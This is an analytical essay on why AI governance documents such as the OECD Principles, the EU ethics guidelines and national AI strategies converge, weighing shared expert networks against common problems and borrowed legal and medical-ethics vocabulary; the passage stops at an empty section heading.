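# Shared experts and the similarity of AI governance documents

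## The documents, the bodies that draft them, and what convergence means

AI governance texts are public documents that set principles, strategy, guidance or rules for artificial intelligence, whether or not they bind anyone. Governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups have written many of them in the past decade. The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 active international initiatives in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), most of the important ones under European or American leadership. The texts closely resemble one another in calling for AI to be transparent, fair, safe and accountable, for it to serve people, and for governments to cooperate. A drafting body, meaning an expert group, committee or secretariat, writes most of these texts before governments or organisations adopt them, and some people have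 sat on more than one such body. It is unclear how much of the similarity those people account for. This matters because, if they account for most of it, one small group's mistake could appear in many countries' rules at once.

### The main texts

The usual starting point is 2019. In April of that year the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In May the ministers of the OECD, an organisation of market democracies that now has 38 members, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI (on inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability) and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and the labour market.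 The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) reports that 42 countries adopted them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the current number of adherents at 47. In June 2019, in Osaka, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles that their negotiators had drawn from the OECD's.

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021 (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024). An Ad Hoc Expert Group had worked on it. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) lists that group, the European one, and others in Singapore and Britain among the specialist committees that governments and international bodies were then setting up.

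The release of ChatGPT prompted another round of documents. In October 2023 the G7 issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, through its Hiroshima process. Days later Britain held the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, and the declaration there began a series that continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (2026). Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The British defence institute RUSI complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had cut discussion of risk almost entirely.

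In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The convention is the first international treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, to enter into force. Each party may choose how to apply it to private companies. That month the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI also published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The General Assembly then created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025.

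The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Its signers promised common methods for evaluating the most advanced models, clearer responsibility for developers and faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. They said they were building on earlier texts and meetings, including the Hiroshima process and the commitments companies made in Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out.

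The list of signatories differs between government websites. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the list remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not. A comparison program would find near-perfect similarity among the three because they are slightly different copies of one text.

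National strategies are a separate category. Ministries or government commissions write them, usually as a mix of investment plan and statement of values, and there are too many to introduce individually. The OECD's database of AI policies had entries from 47 countries in late 2019 and now covers almost 70, by the OECD's count.

### How the OECD Principles got their wording

The European guidelines and the UN advisory body's report are the experts' own texts. For the OECD Principles, governments made the final decisions, and enough participants have described the process to trace the text from stage to stage. Broadly, experts had the most influence at the beginning and governments took over at the end, but the division between them was less clear than the phrase "expert group" suggests.

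Governments started the OECD's work on AI principles. When Japan hosted the G7's ministers in 2016, it handed out a draft list of eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Japan then encouraged the OECD to work on the subject, according to officials from both in the live captions of an Internet Governance Forum session, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee, on which national delegates sit, agreed to form an expert group to work out the scope of the principles.

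Governments then nominated most of the members. The OECD's four standing advisory committees, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, nominated others, and the OECD invited the rest. Of the 55 members on the OECD list, 31 came through national delegations, two from the European Commission, nine through the advisory committees, and 13 by invitation, from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIT and Harvard. Three in five therefore held government seats, though a few of those were professors. Two members ran the French and Canadian national AI strategies. The chair, the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that would later have to approve the draft.

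The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and split part of its work between two subgroups. One took the question of what AI is, under a Mexican telecoms regulator and a Slovenian computer scientist. The other took the "lifecycle" of an AI system, the stages from design to retirement, under an official of the US National Science Foundation and a researcher from the French institute INRIA. Specialists from IBM and from technical standards bodies, who were not full members, helped as well. This is probably where an individual expert had the freest hand over actual words. A definition of "AI system" calls for technical judgement that most diplomats would rather leave to someone else, and the OECD credits the group with exactly these two products, the common understanding of an AI system and the account of its lifecycle. (Legislators elsewhere have since borrowed the definition.)

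The experts' influence on the political content is harder to see, but some of it is visible. After the first meeting, the unions' committee, TUAC, complained in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that many policy proposals on the social effects of AI began and ended with education and training. It wanted collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition to be considered too. The adopted Recommendation asks governments to ensure a "fair transition" for workers, including through "social dialogue", but does not mention collective bargaining. The unions got the vocabulary and part of the substance they wanted, which is a fairly normal result for a lobby with two seats out of 55.

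In early 2019 the group handed over a proposal. The OECD says in one place that it "formed the basis" for the Principles and in another that it "informed" the draft, which could imply quite different degrees of influence. Formally, the digital policy committee developed the draft Recommendation from the group's paper and consulted other OECD bodies on it. In practice the secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, must have done much of the writing. Audrey Plonk, who headed the digital economy policy division, told the Internet Governance Forum that her division "developed the AI principles". Turning a discussion paper into a legal instrument involves many choices of wording, and officials whom people rarely think of as authors make many of them.

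The delegates then negotiated the text, and the committee approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, had sat in the expert group and also attended the committee as a civil society delegate. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019), she reported that the decision came at about four o'clock on the Friday afternoon. Her presence shows that an expert could also attend the governments' negotiations and argue for particular wording, though the agreement itself was the governments' to make. Karine Perset, the OECD official in charge of AI policy, likewise described the process as "multistakeholder" and the result as an agreement between governments.

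In the last stage, ministers adopted the AI text on 22 May and seem to have changed nothing in it. TUAC (2019) reported that ministers at the same meeting could not agree on a substantive joint declaration and settled for a short one listing the instruments their officials had prepared beforehand. The AI text probably passed because officials had left nothing in it to argue about. Adoption still matters for the text's status. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

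Nearly everyone involved has since claimed some of the credit. Japan's vice-minister pointed out how much of her country's 2016 list had survived. USCIB, an American business association, wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. These claims may all be true, but they come from people with reasons to make them, and they do not show who contributed which sentence.

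Government officials have more control over the text now than in 2018. In 2022 the digital policy committee set up a working party of national officials to oversee AI policy. The two bodies prepared the revisions of November 2023, which updated the definition of an AI system, and May 2024, which added material on misinformation, misuse and the environment. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) reports that some readers thought the 2024 changes weakened the language on contesting decisions and on algorithmic bias. There are more expert groups than before, but under the OECD terms of reference they are advisory and may not issue guidance in the organisation's name. The secretariat selects their co-chairs after consulting member countries, and a bare majority can count as "rough consensus". Members may not release material from the discussions without permission, a reasonable rule for frank debate that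 also makes it hard to trace where a phrase came from.

### What convergence means, and what it does not prove

Convergence means that texts grow more alike over time, whatever the cause. Policy diffusion is one possible cause, in which one government's or organisation's policy choice changes the choices of others. Text reuse means that drafters carry wording from one document into another, word for word or with small edits. Any of these can occur without the others. A state legislature might copy a definition of AI and attach it to a rule that nobody else has, which would be reuse with very little convergence. Finding convergence requires comparing texts from at least two dates, because two documents that resemble each other in 2026 may have resembled each other more in 2019. The summit declarations show why dates matter. The Paris summit of 2025 made risk a minor topic, and the Paris Call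 of 2026 put loss of control over AI back among the things that signers must guard against.

A computer can easily score how alike two documents are in wording or meaning, but a high score doesn't show why they are alike. For example, transparency was on Japan's list of principles in 2016 and is in the OECD text of 2019. It was also among the principles of the IEEE, the engineers' association, which had started its own ethics initiative in 2015. Japanese professors and an IEEE director sat in the OECD's expert group, so either earlier list could have shaped the later one through them. But any sensible committee that asked what people need from a machine that makes opaque decisions about them would also list transparency, so its presence in all three documents doesn't show whether one influenced another. Statisticians know a version of this as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected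 in 1889 that societies with the same customs might have inherited them from a common source and so could not count as independent cases.

Shared ideas are even harder to trace than shared wording. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the same three ideas in texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and NATO: that AI opens a new era, that it is inevitable, and that it combines opposites such as promise and danger. Texts can share these ideas without having a sentence in common, which leaves no wording to match. The drafters may have read one another's texts, or they may all have picked up the ideas from the press.

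The G20 principles are the opposite case. When Perset described them in 2019 as similar to the OECD's, Yoichi Iida, who had led the G20 talks and was about to chair the OECD's digital policy committee, corrected her, saying "actually, they are identical". The wording matches, the OECD text came first, and the man who led the negotiations says where the text came from. Few cases are so well documented. In the others, a good argument for diffusion depends on finding a route by which the earlier text reached the later drafters, and preferably an oddity that two committees would be unlikely to produce separately. A peculiar phrase is stronger evidence than ten mentions of fairness, and a copied mistake is stronger still.

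Where diffusion does occur, political scientists usually explain it by one of four mechanisms, illustrated here with invented AI examples. In learning, a government changes course because it has seen results elsewhere. One country makes hospitals log the errors of diagnostic software, fewer cancers are missed, and a neighbour's health ministry reads the evaluation and adopts the rule. In competition, a government acts to avoid losing business, as when a city opens a test zone for driverless lorries, three firms move there, and a neighbouring city opens one too. In coercion, a more powerful body applies pressure, as when a development bank will lend for a digital identity scheme only if the borrower first passes a law on AI risk assessments. In emulation, a government copies a policy because respected peers have it, without evidence that it works. A small state might create an AI ethics council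 because every member of an organisation it hopes to join has one, without checking what those councils have done.

All four can produce laws with the same wording, so telling them apart takes evidence about motives and timing as well as text. Shared drafters, the people or organisations that helped to write or formally advised on two or more of the texts, are hard to place in this scheme. If one consultant writes the same paragraph for two ministries that never look at each other's work, there is text reuse and possibly convergence, but neither government's choice has influenced the other's.

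There are three competing views of the similarity between AI governance documents. The first is that a common community of experts, which the political scientist Peter Haas would call an epistemic community, has written its shared beliefs into one document after another. The second is that the documents would look much the same whoever had drafted them, because governments face similar problems, watch their rivals and are under pressure from the same powerful markets. The third is that the documents are less similar than they seem, because their wording agrees but they diverge when applied. These views differ on four questions: how many people the drafting bodies share, how much language the drafters copied, whether the documents leave out the same issues, and whether common drafting is worth its risks.

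## The view that a shared expert community makes the texts alike

This view rests on an argument from Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* to a journal issue on international cooperation asked why states with different interests sometimes settle on the same policy for a technical problem. He argued that officials who don't understand a problem ask specialists, and if the specialists in several countries see it the same way, their governments come to see it that way too. The contributors to the issue applied the idea to nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and the ozone layer.

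Haas counted a group of experts as an epistemic community only if its members shared values that gave them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would fix it, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a practical policy project. Economists as a whole share methods but not values, so they are only a profession, though the Keynesians among them might qualify. A trade association has a common project, but its members need not agree about causes. As a test, Haas suggested that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would carry on. This test is hard to apply to AI ethics, because evidence could refute few of the field's central claims.

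### Why AI looked like a good case

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when governments are uncertain, either because a policy's success depends on what other states do or because nobody can fully estimate its consequences. Officials often admit this uncertainty and ask for help only after a crisis. Advice matters most when a government is regulating something for the first time and has no settled opinions about it. Experts then keep their influence by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their outlook can outlast the crisis.

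AI policy after 2016 fits this well. Officials wanted advice on a technology that was new to most of them, and the companies building it sold across borders, so no government could settle the rules alone. In 2016 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to interest the EU in the ethics of AI, and many people told him he was wasting their time, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). Over the next two years, the European Parliament asked for ethical principles for robotics, the French data protection authority ran a national inquiry into algorithms, and a German commission reported on how self-driving cars should handle moral dilemmas. In 2018 the European Commission appointed Floridi to the group that would write its ethics guidelines.

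ChatGPT was a second shock, and the Commission again turned to outside experts. In September 2024 it appointed 13 of them to draft a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and about 1,000 other participants gave feedback (Euronews, 2025).

Haas put two limits on his theory. He thought the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. He also wrote that epistemic communities supply a consensus but "do not necessarily generate truth". A community can therefore spread a mistake through 40 governments as easily as a good idea.

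### How wording could travel

Haas was writing about ideas. Explaining why documents resemble each other also requires showing how wording passes from one drafting body to the next, and the possible routes should leave different evidence in the record.

The simplest way for shared experts to make texts alike is for one person to sit on two bodies and carry a phrase from one to the other. Haas advised looking for names that recur on delegation lists, among the people who write background reports and among those who brief diplomats. A name on a list shows only that someone was present, so a convincing case also needs the phrase to appear in the second body's drafts after the person arrives, and to be missing from similar texts by bodies that person never joined.

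Secretariat staff can carry wording between processes whose expert members never meet. This is harder to detect than shared membership, because membership lists usually leave out permanent staff. The evidence would be a hosting agreement, the acknowledgments in a background paper, or the same passage in the texts of two bodies that share staff but not members.

The OECD is the body best placed to make the texts alike in this way. By 2021 AI governance was crowded and had no central authority, but much of it centred on the OECD. The G20 had adopted its principles. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had promoted and 15 founding members launched in June 2020, committed itself to the same principles and put its secretariat at the OECD. The OECD had also opened a public observatory of AI policies and set up a standing network of experts. It cannot legislate, and its influence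 comes from its reputation for expertise, its ability to bring governments together, and having had a finished text ready when others wanted one. Similar wording in forums with few members in common could therefore come from a single source.

But organisational ties like these do not show that any particular sentence passed from one document to another, and power politics helped to create them. The United States long resisted the Global Partnership because it feared the body would lead to regulation that held back innovation. It joined once it saw the partnership as a way to limit China's influence over AI rules. Expert advice was available throughout, so a change in strategic calculation probably explains why it joined.

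Wording also passes from one document to another when a drafter edits an earlier text. Stix (2021) notes in *Foundations for the future* that governments facing unexpected change often draw on existing policy texts and legal frameworks, because that can be quicker than developing something new. This kind of reuse should leave long runs of identical words, or principles in the same order, and the first draft should be closer to the source than the final version. Early drafts are therefore more useful to a researcher than the adopted text. EUobserver reports that Google's representative in the EU group, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed pasting part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations, and the other members refused. The published text would not reveal this, and outsiders know of it only because members talked to reporters.

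Finally, two committees with no members, staff or drafts in common may have read the same few reports. In that case their footnotes should overlap, and their texts should share ideas and vocabulary more than whole sentences. An obscure source cited in both texts is better evidence of shared reading than a famous one, which proves little because so many documents cite it.

### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

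*The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, by Nicola Palladino, a political scientist at the University of Salerno, is the most thorough attempt to find an epistemic community in AI policy. He studied the High-Level Expert Group that the Commission set up in 2018. Of its 52 members, 19 sat in a personal capacity, 30 represented organisations such as companies, universities and trade unions, one represented small digital firms, and two came from EU bodies. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and finished the guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines turn four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) into seven requirements, which cover human control over AI systems, safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, accountability, and the well-being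 of society and the environment.

Palladino first used the members' CVs to list the organisations each person had belonged to, worked for or studied at, and connected any two members who had one in common. Twenty-nine of the 52 formed a single network, built around the engineers' association IEEE, IBM, and various European institutions and advisory bodies. Seven others, all from private firms, were linked only to one another. The remaining 16, including most of the civil society members, had no links.

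Some of these links are weak. Palladino counted places of study, and he treated time at the Max Planck Institute as a shared background even for members who had been at different sites, although Max Planck institutes work in fields as different as astronomy and tax law. His better evidence is that many members had already written or signed the same documents: the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, and an ethical framework by a project called AI4People. Each document had backers from different parts of the network. So before the group first met, a number of its members had already agreed on what a list of AI principles should look like.

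Next he studied members' beliefs by collecting their articles, reports and public statements, from before the group's creation where he could, and marking the ideas in them by hand. He found usable material for 40 of the 52 members. Of these, 28 held that AI brings both benefits and risks, 25 wanted it to be "human-centric", 24 wanted values built into the design of systems, and 23 called for transparency. The ideas overlapped enough that the members did not divide into separate camps. Opinions really differed only on regulation, where business members warned against heavy rules and civil society members asked for new laws.

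Palladino concluded that the group had brought together an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its members valued fundamental rights. They believed that ethical AI would win public trust, which would let the technology spread. They accepted testing, measurement and audit as ways to settle claims, and they shared the project of human-centric AI. He also found almost all of their earlier arguments in the finished guidelines.

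The evidence supports a weaker claim. Almost anyone the Commission might have invited would say that AI has benefits and risks, and Palladino has no comparison group, such as 40 AI commentators who were not invited. Only 14 of the 40 members studied had written about accountability and 13 about non-discrimination, yet both became requirements. Members may have believed in these principles without writing about them, but the principles could equally have come from European law or somebody else's list, and the members could have accepted them in the meetings. The Commission did not publish transcripts of the meetings, so Palladino's study cannot show who contributed which phrase.

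Palladino also studied only one case. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research in Haas's tradition looks at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Palladino's group was broader and included companies, unions and consumer organisations. Haas wanted researchers to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and to look at policy before and after it arrived.

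Palladino's argument is stronger when he traces the group's ideas into later policy. The Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 relied on the guidelines before the group had finished them. In April 2019 the Commission welcomed the seven requirements in a policy paper on "human-centric" AI. Its White Paper of February 2020 revisited them and found that existing law already covered most of them. It suggested new binding duties only for high-risk uses, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, and a voluntary label for other uses.

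Beyond Brussels, Palladino counted more than 12 national and international documents that cite the guidelines. He names ten, including the AI strategies of Italy, Finland, Norway and Serbia. The guidelines reached these documents through citation, which anyone can check. He adds that AXA, IBM and SAP endorsed or cited the guidelines in their own policies, but group members had ties to all three companies, so this is weak evidence of how far the ideas spread.

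The connection continues after his study ends. When the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it used five of the seven requirements, according to EUobserver, and dismissed environmental and social well-being in a footnote as too vague for a legal act. The group's second report, which the European Commission describes as 33 recommendations on policy and investment, came out in June 2019. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that the members wanted AI governed according to risk, eight months before the White Paper took the same approach. The group did not invent the idea, since EU data protection law already scaled some duties to risk.

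### Networks that reach into the EU

If experts carry ideas into the EU, some of those ideas should come from national bodies. In *From Pretoria to Brussels*, Sabbaghian and Singh (2025) look for such ideas in France, Germany and South Africa. They propose three channels through which the ideas travel: consultations and peer review, experts who serve on several boards, and shared forums such as UNESCO's ethics committees. Their French case is the data protection authority's 2017 inquiry, which drew 3,000 participants to 45 events and produced two founding principles, fairness and vigilance. They say both principles later informed the EU guidelines.

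Fairness is in the guidelines, but it is also in nearly every other text on AI ethics. Vigilance is more unusual, and it is not among the four principles or the seven requirements. Guidelines borrowed from another text would more likely include it. The German case has a similar problem. Sabbaghian and Singh show that a German commission wrote early rules for self-driving cars and that German experts worked closely with French ones, but a resemblance between those efforts and later EU policy does not establish that they shaped it.

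South Africa is the most interesting case because, if the account is right, ideas also flow from poorer countries to Brussels. The article describes a "Fair AI" framework, developed at the research organisation RIA, that stresses restorative justice and care. It says the framework entered EU deliberations and helped shape the AI Act's emphasis on transparency and high-risk uses. The evidence is one interview with RIA's own lead ethicist in August 2025, when the Act was already law. Elsewhere, the article says the framework took its high-risk categories and transparency duties from the Act. The borrowing it documents most clearly therefore runs from Brussels to Pretoria, which is still an example of expert transmission, but in the direction most people would have expected.

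### Industry seats and the deleted "red lines"

Several members of the EU group would not recognise the like-minded community that Palladino describes. Klöver and Fanta interviewed some of them for *No red lines* when the guidelines came out, and counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, against four experts in ethics. EUobserver also counts 26 business members, in a total of 56 that probably includes replacements. Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission had replaced departing members from a reserve list, and gave the final total as 50, with 23 from industry. Business had about half of the seats by any of these counts.

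The main quarrel was over uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define such "red lines". After several workshops they had a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then said they would leave if the term "non-negotiable" stayed in the document, Metzinger told EUobserver. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to take it out. The final text speaks of "critical concerns" instead. (The AI Act that the Commission proposed two years later did ban a few uses outright, among them social scoring by public authorities, so the idea survived even though the guidelines dropped the phrase.)

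Critics also pointed to the academics' funding. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google paid for. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said funders had no influence on his work, and Renda said Google had played no part in choosing him and had never interfered. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that money need not change anyone's mind, but that academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it funds. If he is right, a panel of sincere, independent people could still lean towards the industry.

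Haas's theory allows for division, since he expected intense argument inside an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were really several factions, held together by common ground against their rivals. Whether the EU group fits the theory depends on what it argued about and how it settled the argument. Threatening to walk out over a word is how interest groups bargain, and it has nothing to do with evidence. By Haas's definition, then, some of the 52 were probably lobbyists working alongside an epistemic community, not members of it. Palladino's network fits this reading better than his conclusion does, because the seven company members with links only to one another look like a separate bloc.

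The other deleted section, drafted by Metzinger and others, covered long-term risks, such as AI systems that become too intelligent to control. Klöver and Fanta report that the objection came chiefly from two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, who threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. It was reduced to a footnote recording that many members thought such scenarios unrealistic. In this case, specialists defended their view of what was credible, and every government that later cited the guidelines was citing the resulting text. If shared experts do cause several texts to leave out the same issue, this is roughly how it would happen.

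The same dispute has followed the Commission's later appointments. Euronews reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had complained that AI companies had special workshops with the chairs drafting the 2025 code of practice. In June 2026 the two groups joined others in asking the Commission to withdraw its choice of AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*).

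### Who chooses the experts

A sceptic could accept this evidence and still deny that the experts caused the similarity. Governments appoint the panels, and if they pick people who already agree with them, the experts' text will match the government's policy without having changed it.

Haas anticipated this objection. He conceded that leaders sometimes ask for advice only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But he argued that experts called in for such reasons can still steer a government towards goals it did not have at the start. To answer the sceptic, then, one has to find a point where the policy changed after the experts gave their advice.

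The EU record gives this view mixed support. The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, before it appointed the expert group. That strategy already argued that people would accept AI only if they trusted it, and that Europe should protect fundamental rights while promoting innovation. The Commission therefore held the general philosophy of the guidelines before the experts wrote them. The group did produce the seven requirements, most of which the Commission adopted, and these gave its legislation a structure that the 2018 strategy lacked. On this evidence, the experts had little effect on the direction of EU policy but a fair amount on its vocabulary, and shared vocabulary makes documents look alike.

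The objection also explains less about similarity between governments. A ministry that hires advisers who agree with it will get a text that suits that ministry. For 40 ministries to get matching texts this way, they must either have already wanted the same things, in which case the experts don't explain the similarity, or have drawn on the same small pool of people. The second possibility is hard to distinguish from the epistemic community that the objection was meant to rule out. Knowing how much choice each government had in appointing its experts would help to separate the two. The Commission seems to have had some choice, since internal documents obtained by EUobserver show that officials had first planned a group with more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

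## The view that other forces make the texts alike

Governments' AI documents might look much alike even if no two governments had consulted the same expert. They were writing about the same technology, many already had similar laws, their companies sold into the same European market, and their officials could read one another's strategies online. Each of these forces should leave a pattern in the texts that a network of shared experts would not, which gives some way to distinguish the explanations.

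### Governments facing the same problem

A ministry that began drafting an AI strategy in 2019 was considering much the same products as every other ministry, often from the same few companies. It was short of engineers, and its public had read alarming things about algorithms. These conditions allowed few sensible responses, and almost any committee would have proposed to fund research, train people, protect personal data and use AI ethically. On this view, the European Commission and the OECD would have produced roughly the same lists even if they had picked different experts.

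If that is right, strategies should cover the same subjects but seldom use the same sentences. Countries with no link to the usual expert circles should cover those subjects too, and solutions should vary with local conditions. If shared drafters were the cause, the similarity would be strongest among the governments they had advised and would extend to the phrasing.

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, made one of the fullest counts of what national strategies contain. They checked 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had a strategy devoted to AI. They excluded documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 74 national strategies. An updated strategy counted as a separate document, so a country could appear more than once. They read the whole collection to draw up a list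 of codes for the strategies' goals, their approaches to reaching those goals, and the principles they invoke. They then reread everything, marked each code as present or absent, saved the passage that justified each mark, and added up the marks by year of publication.

Seventy-one of the 74 strategies support national AI research, and 68 name ethical use of AI as a principle. Sixty-one aim to build national capacity, and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 list human rights among their goals. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that research and ethics have become the minimum for a credible strategy, and that national strategies have been growing more alike, and more quickly since 2020.

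Faveri and Bhasin's evidence for growing similarity is weak. Their charts show how many strategies contained each code in each year, which depends heavily on how many strategies came out, from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They acknowledge this problem and explain that percentages would be no better when some years have so few documents. Only three strategies lack support for research, so governments seem to have agreed on it almost from the beginning. The change over time is easier to believe for explainability and reliability, which became noticeably more common after 2020.

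The design also cannot identify causes. A strategy gets the same mark for supporting research whether its government copied Canada's 2017 strategy, hired a consultant who had worked on it, or came up with the idea independently. Faveri and Bhasin did not record who wrote the strategies or compare their wording, and they suggest causal mechanisms as a subject for future research. The English-only sample may also exaggerate the similarity, because a government that publishes in English is probably writing partly for foreign readers and has more reason to use the international vocabulary.

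Still, a common problem should produce such near-universal support for research, and Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, found more of the predicted pattern. She compared strategies from 25 countries at different income levels on eight themes, such as workforce training and environmental effects. All the governments were struggling with the same broad issues but had chosen different solutions. For example, some had extensive subsidies and tax credits for firms, while others barely mentioned such measures.

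If local conditions shape the solutions, countries that resemble each other should write similar plans. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) report that they had looked for this pattern among culturally similar countries and found relatively little, perhaps because AI policy was still so young. They then scored 34 national strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes: data management, algorithmic management (ethics, bias, transparency and trust), governance, capacity development, target industries and public services. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles, none of them an obvious cultural match: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The United States scored high on all six attributes, while neighbouring Canada scored low on all six.

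Only three pairs among the 34 countries match, but this does not show that their strategies are unusually different. Six attributes with three levels each allow 729 profiles, and 34 countries make 561 pairs. If the scores were random and the levels equally common, fewer than one pair would be expected to match. The levels were not equally common, so chance would produce somewhat more matches. The scores also depend on how many topics a strategy mentions, which favours long documents over ones like Canada's 2017 strategy, which was mainly a research funding programme.

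A few weeks later the same researchers published a result that seems to point the other way. In *National AI Strategic Plans for the Public versus Private Sectors*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2024) used standard measures of national culture and found that the 34 countries' plans were consistent with their cultures. Collectivist countries with a strong focus on tasks tended to write more detailed plans. Both findings can be true, since culture could affect how much detail a government prefers without making any two plans match.

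Computer groupings of the strategies also disagree. An analysis of 54 plans published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found EU, Latin American, East Asian and British-influenced clusters, and placed Spain prominently in the Latin American one. The groups in Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* (2026) rarely match either regions or the familiar American, European and Chinese blocs, and one of them contains Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates. If the Spanish result holds up, shared problems can't explain it, because Spain's problems with AI are surely closer to Italy's than to Peru's. A common language could explain it, since officials copy most easily from texts they can read. But experts also move more easily between countries that share a language, so the clusters don't show whether copying or shared advice made the texts alike.

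### Words from medical ethics and older law

Drafters with a deadline can also borrow terms that ethicists and lawyers established long ago. If this explains the similarity, the shared vocabulary should be older than any AI committee, and the documents should agree more closely on subjects that older rules cover, such as privacy, than on new ones. The same terms should also appear in documents by people outside AI policy circles.

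The best example is medical ethics. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In 2018 AI4People, whose ethical framework some members of the EU's expert group had backed, adopted all four and added explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. The EU group's draft of December 2018 had the same five principles. The final guidelines dropped beneficence and changed non-maleficence to "prevention of harm" and justice to "fairness", so three of their four principles come from medical ethics by way of AI4People.

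This fits the expert-network view too. Floridi chaired AI4People's scientific committee and then sat in the EU group, so he and his colleagues probably brought the old words with them. But a later text that lists autonomy and justice may not draw on the EU group at all, because its drafters could have remembered the principles from a university course. Explicability is better evidence of influence, since it is not one of the textbook's principles and few people use the word in ordinary English.

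Documents take wording from older law in much the same way. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission promised an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler note in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2026). The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, has had a wider reach. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), companies that offer large language models still follow the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies. Only the French company Mistral referred explicitly to the EU's AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. Company lawyers presumably write these policies, and they can take terms from the GDPR without any contact with AI ethicists.

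### The European market and European authority

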